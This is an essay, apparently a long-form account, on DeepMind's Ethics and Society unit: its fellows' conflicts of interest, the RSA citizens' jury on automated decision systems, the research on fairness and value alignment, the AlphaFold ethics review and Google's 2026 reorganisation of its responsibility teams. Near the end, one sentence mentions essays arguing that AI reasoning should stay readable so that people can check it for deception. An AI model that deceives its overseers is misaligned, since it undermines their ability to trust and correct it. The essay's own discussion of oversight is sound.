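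The Broad Institute's *James Manyika* (2022), a biography dated that April, lists five other fellowships but not this one. Schmidt Sciences' later *James Manyika* also omits it. The fellowship's end date is unknown. It may have overlapped with the Google job for a few months, or it may have ended earlier while old biographies continued to list it.

Manyika also had some ties to the industry in 2017. He had advised the chief executives of many leading technology companies while at McKinsey, whose business depended on such clients. Nothing suggests that he softened his advice to DeepMind in the hope of a job, but outsiders cannot check because there is no public record of that advice.

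ACOBA reviewed Harding's move from government and published its conditions. The fellows, by comparison, are not known to have faced any such review or waiting period. A fellow has far less power than a government adviser, so a long ban would have been excessive, but DeepMind could easily have announced when a fellowship ended and why.

Manyika's responsibilities at Google grew in April 2023, when the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain and he took charge of Google Research, whose work included responsible AI (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). By June 2026 he was senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society (Nuwer, 2026, *James Manyika*).

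One argument for such appointments is that an executive who reports to Pichai can probably do more to change Google's behaviour than an unpaid adviser to a small research unit. But the public can no longer treat that executive's opinions as an outsider's. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Manyika argued that AI was too important not to regulate and that its capabilities should not outrun the management of its risks. He could have made the same argument as a fellow in 2017, but by 2026 he was making it on behalf of a company that the rules would bind.

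## What the unit did and what became of it

### Public events and a citizens' jury

The unit started with public events. TechCentral.ie had reported that it would hold discussions as well as do and fund research, and before the end of 2017 it hosted a session at Wired magazine's British festival. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who leads the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, opened the session with a talk on bias in algorithms, according to MIT Media Lab's *Poet of Code @ WIRED Festival UK*. DeepMind's review of its year, *2017* (2017), adds that the speakers also discussed restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons. They included people from Human Rights Watch, the British armed forces and Article 36, the campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control". The unit had plainly not picked a friendly panel, but neither algorithmic bias nor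 autonomous weapons had much to do with the hospital work for which DeepMind was then being criticised.

DeepMind said it also supported public discussions about AI held by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. This was slightly awkward because the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had looked to the Royal Society for advice independent of the company, though supporting a public discussion is very different from paying for advice.

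The best documented project was a citizens' jury run by a charity, the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA). A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who question experts over several days and then answer a policy question. This one had to decide when, if ever, automated decision systems are appropriate, meaning computer systems that make or inform decisions about a person or a business.

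The RSA first commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,074 British adults in April 2018. Balaram, Greenham and Leonard reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 32 per cent knew AI was used to make decisions, and only 9 per cent knew of automated decisions in criminal justice. About 60 per cent opposed such systems in criminal justice, and as many opposed them in the workplace. A survey like this mostly records first reactions to something people have barely heard of, which is a good reason to follow it with a jury.

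The RSA's final report, *Democratising decisions about technology*, describes the design. Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales met on four days between May and October 2018. A market research company recruited a mix of ages, ethnicities and social backgrounds, with roughly equal numbers who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. Participants heard from 24 expert witnesses, whom the RSA chose with help from a nine-member advisory board. Anyone who attended every session earned £355.

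The jurors' opinions varied with how much they trusted the institution using the software:

| Use | What jurors were open to | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and promotion | An unbiased assessment of whether someone deserves a pay rise | Hidden criteria, and software that learns to favour white men from a company full of them |
| Health care | Use across the NHS, which they trusted and knew to be short of resources | A lack of empathy, and patients' data ending up with insurers |
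| Policing | Software that informs an officer's or a judge's decision | Racial bias, and facial recognition that scans people who have done nothing wrong |

One of the police examples was a tool Durham Constabulary used to predict reoffending. It drew on 34 variables to help custody officers identify people at moderate risk, who could then join a programme and avoid prosecution. Jurors liked it slightly better than facial recognition, perhaps because it could keep someone out of court. But they objected to its use of postcodes, and some doubted that 62 per cent accuracy was good enough.

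The RSA recognised that a jury resembling the whole population can leave minority voices unheard, so it held two extra workshops with more than 20 young people, mainly men, from ethnic minorities. Some of them thought that perfectly accurate facial recognition might be fairer than a police officer's judgement. Others pointed out that accuracy would not help if the police had filled the database unfairly.

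The jurors wanted people to keep making the important decisions, with software limited to predictions. They also asked for independent audits, a legal right to an explanation and a right of appeal. They said organisations should collect no more data than a system needs. By that standard, the Royal Free would have struggled to justify the records it gave DeepMind.

The RSA states that DeepMind commissioned and funded the jury but had no part in devising or running it, which fits the unit's promise not to influence the research it paid for. The RSA's acknowledgements do not say how much DeepMind paid. Jurors considered how employers, hospitals and police forces should use AI, a more comfortable subject for DeepMind than what a laboratory should build.

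It is unclear whether DeepMind changed any of its work in response. The RSA warned that a dialogue can damage public trust if nobody acts on the results. Singh (2019), in *talk about artificial intelligence*, wrote that the RSA had turned the jurors' conditions into a toolkit for other organisations and had then discussed the purchase of AI systems with NHSX, the health service's technology unit.

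### Grants to universities

Less is documented about grants. The unit had promised to be open about whom it funded, and Quartz counted nine partner institutions at the unit's launch. But DeepMind's later account of its university grants does not give names or amounts.

In answer to a journalist's questions, DeepMind named one recipient, telling the New Statesman (2019) that it was proud to have supported the University of Oxford with several "unrestricted donations". Oxford employed Nick Bostrom, one of the unit's six fellows, so DeepMind had given money to at least one fellow's employer. There is no sign that any of it went to Bostrom's institute. The magazine attributed the donations to DeepMind as a whole, so they may not have come from the unit's budget.

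Oxford told the magazine that its researchers always acknowledge funding when they publish. Those acknowledgements help readers of a particular paper, but they do not show the public how much a department depends on one company. The Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for studying technology and society, refused to disclose the value of its individual grants from Google, although many other organisations had answered the same question. DeepMind could have disclosed its own grants by publishing a one-page list.

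### Research on fairness and values

DeepMind researchers also published work on the unit's themes. Two papers give a fair idea of it, one mathematical and one philosophical.

*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), by Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac of DeepMind, is about how to tell whether a difference between two groups is unfair. For example, a university might admit half of its engineering applicants and a tenth of its English applicants. If 100 women and 100 men apply, and 80 of the women choose English while 80 of the men choose engineering, the university will admit 18 women and 42 men, even though each department admits women and men at the same rate.

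Chiappa and Isaac draw a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here, sex can affect admission directly, if a department discriminates, or indirectly, through the choice of subject. The direct path is unfair, but in this example it has no effect. Whether the indirect path is unfair depends on why the women chose English. If they simply preferred it, the gap may be acceptable, but if their schools had steered them away from engineering, it may not be. Once someone has labelled each path fair or unfair, a statistician can estimate how much of the gap comes from the unfair ones and design a model that leaves that part out.

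They applied this to the reoffending tool that ProPublica had investigated. The tool's maker had replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chiappa and Isaac argued that neither this measure nor ProPublica's comparison of errors is enough if discrimination has already shaped the data, for example because police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily and so arrest more people there.

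The method's weakness is that somebody has to draw the diagram and decide which paths are fair, and people will disagree about both. I don't count this too heavily against it, because the simpler measures also depend on such judgements and make them harder to see.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who joined DeepMind the year the unit launched, asked more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) what an AI system should be aligned with. A system that follows instructions literally may do something its user never meant. One that infers what people want from their behaviour will also pick up their bad habits and prejudices. Gabriel therefore preferred to align AI with moral principles. He thought researchers needed to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, but did not first have to find the one true morality.

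He suggested three ways to look for them. One is to start from ideas that many cultures already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's views through voting or a similar method. The argument is conceptual, with no experimental results, and he left open who would run the process and whether a company would have to accept the outcome. The RSA's jury was a small attempt at something similar. Balaram and colleagues had defined ethical AI as AI based on values that the public works out in discussion with experts.

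Gabriel's question has become practical now that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave. His work has moved on to AI assistants that act on a user's behalf, the subject of Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025).

It is less clear whether the unit kept its promise to begin publishing in early 2018. Chiappa and Thomas Gillam released an earlier paper on causal fairness that February, which would count if Chiappa belonged to the unit, but she may have been on DeepMind's technical staff. The RSA's first report also came out in 2018, but RSA researchers wrote it. DeepMind's account of the unit gives no headcount, so it does not show whether the team grew to 25.

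### Ethics review inside DeepMind

There is less public evidence of the unit's work on its other aim, helping technologists. The best evidence is from 2022 and concerns a committee that may have had no formal link to the unit. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to assess DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. Its members included ethicists, engineers, safety researchers and policy staff.

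Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before releasing it, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. It had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions. The experts persuaded it to include them with clear labels, because biologists need to know which results to trust. They also thought AlphaFold would not make it much easier to do harm, and many favoured free access. The committee endorsed the release, and DeepMind eventually published more than 200 million predicted structures.

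This is the sort of advice Legassick and Harding had in mind in 2017, and it changed what DeepMind released. But it was an easy test of DeepMind's willingness to take advice, because the openness the experts recommended also brought the company a great deal of prestige. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that reviewers regularly suggested research "to change or slow", but the claim would have been more persuasive if they had named a project the committee delayed.

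### How the unit's name disappeared

DeepMind Ethics and Society seems to have faded out without an announced closure. The RSA thanked "DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme" in its 2018 report, but its acknowledgements in October 2019 mentioned only DeepMind. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, lists the unit as "put to rest" but gives no closing date. It links to a copy of the unit's web page saved on 1 August 2019, so the page was still online then.

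Later that month Mustafa Suleyman, the unit's sponsor, went on leave, and in December he announced that he was moving to Google. His departure probably weakened the unit. It may also have led DeepMind to drop the name, but that is a guess based on timing.

An undated profile from Jesus College, Cambridge, describes Harding as the former head of DeepMind's "Policy and Partnerships team", a research and engagement unit that she founded to explore "the real-world impacts of artificial intelligence". In the launch post, DeepMind (2017) said that Ethics and Society would help it to "explore and understand the real-world impacts of AI". The wording is so close that the team was probably Ethics and Society under a new name.

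But a simple renaming does not explain all the evidence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *William Hawkins*, a student profile from September 2023 or later, refers to "DeepMind's Ethics team". Harding's more recent biography at the Bennett School of Public Policy credits her with co-founding DeepMind's "policy, ethics and socio-technical teams". My best guess is that DeepMind first brought the unit into Harding's policy department and later divided the work among several teams.

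If so, the change worsened the possible conflict between Harding's policy job and her research role, because a single "Policy and Partnerships" team would have put both under one name.

### Harding at Cambridge

Harding went to Cambridge on secondment, remaining attached to DeepMind while she worked at the university. Jesus College describes her subject there as historical approaches to governing new technologies. She has since left DeepMind and now directs the university's AI and Geopolitics Project. She also runs Formation Advisory, a firm that advises chief executives on AI strategy, so she still has a commercial interest in the industry.

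Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) argues that politicians and ordinary citizens should shape AI rather than leave it to the people who build it. She draws on the history of the space race, the early internet and in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The IVF example is the most relevant to ethics work inside companies. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on embryo research. The committee recommended a limit of 14 days on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990.

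Unlike DeepMind's unit, Warnock's committee had a mandate from government and a legislature that could turn its advice into law. The committee was closer to the standing commission that MPs had proposed in 2016 than to anything Harding built at DeepMind. This does not necessarily mean that she came to see the unit as a mistake. A company still needs people who can apply outside rules to unfinished research, and the Warnock committee took two years to report, which is a long time in AI.

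### Google's 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026, news emerged that Google would move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind in early September. They would join global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. The team was more than three times the planned size of the 2017 unit, and it is unclear whether the two were connected.

Besides worrying about the team's independence, some staff feared that it would become worse at spotting risks in new models, including cybersecurity threats, according to DIGITIMES. This objection is practical, because anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities needs to see it early and needs the engineers to take the results seriously.

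Google had made much the same argument in 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both moves are defensible. Global affairs works across the whole company, so its staff might find it easier to influence products that DeepMind does not control, and they would be close to the people who answer to regulators. But Google would have to explain why being near the models mattered so much in 2024 and less two years later.

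DeepMind was changing leaders at the same time. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the first-named author of the AlphaFold article, would run the laboratory while remaining Google's chief AI architect. He had publicly defended a review process that put ethicists in the same room as engineers, and the laboratory he now ran was losing many of its responsibility staff.

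In September the company also introduced the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on artificial general intelligence and its effects on society. They include an assessment of eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption and an argument that developers should keep AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote the opening essay. Manyika, by then a Google executive, had advised the 2017 unit as an outsider. The Institute resembles the public half of what Legassick and Harding set out to do, but it can publish essays without anyone advising engineers while a project is under way.
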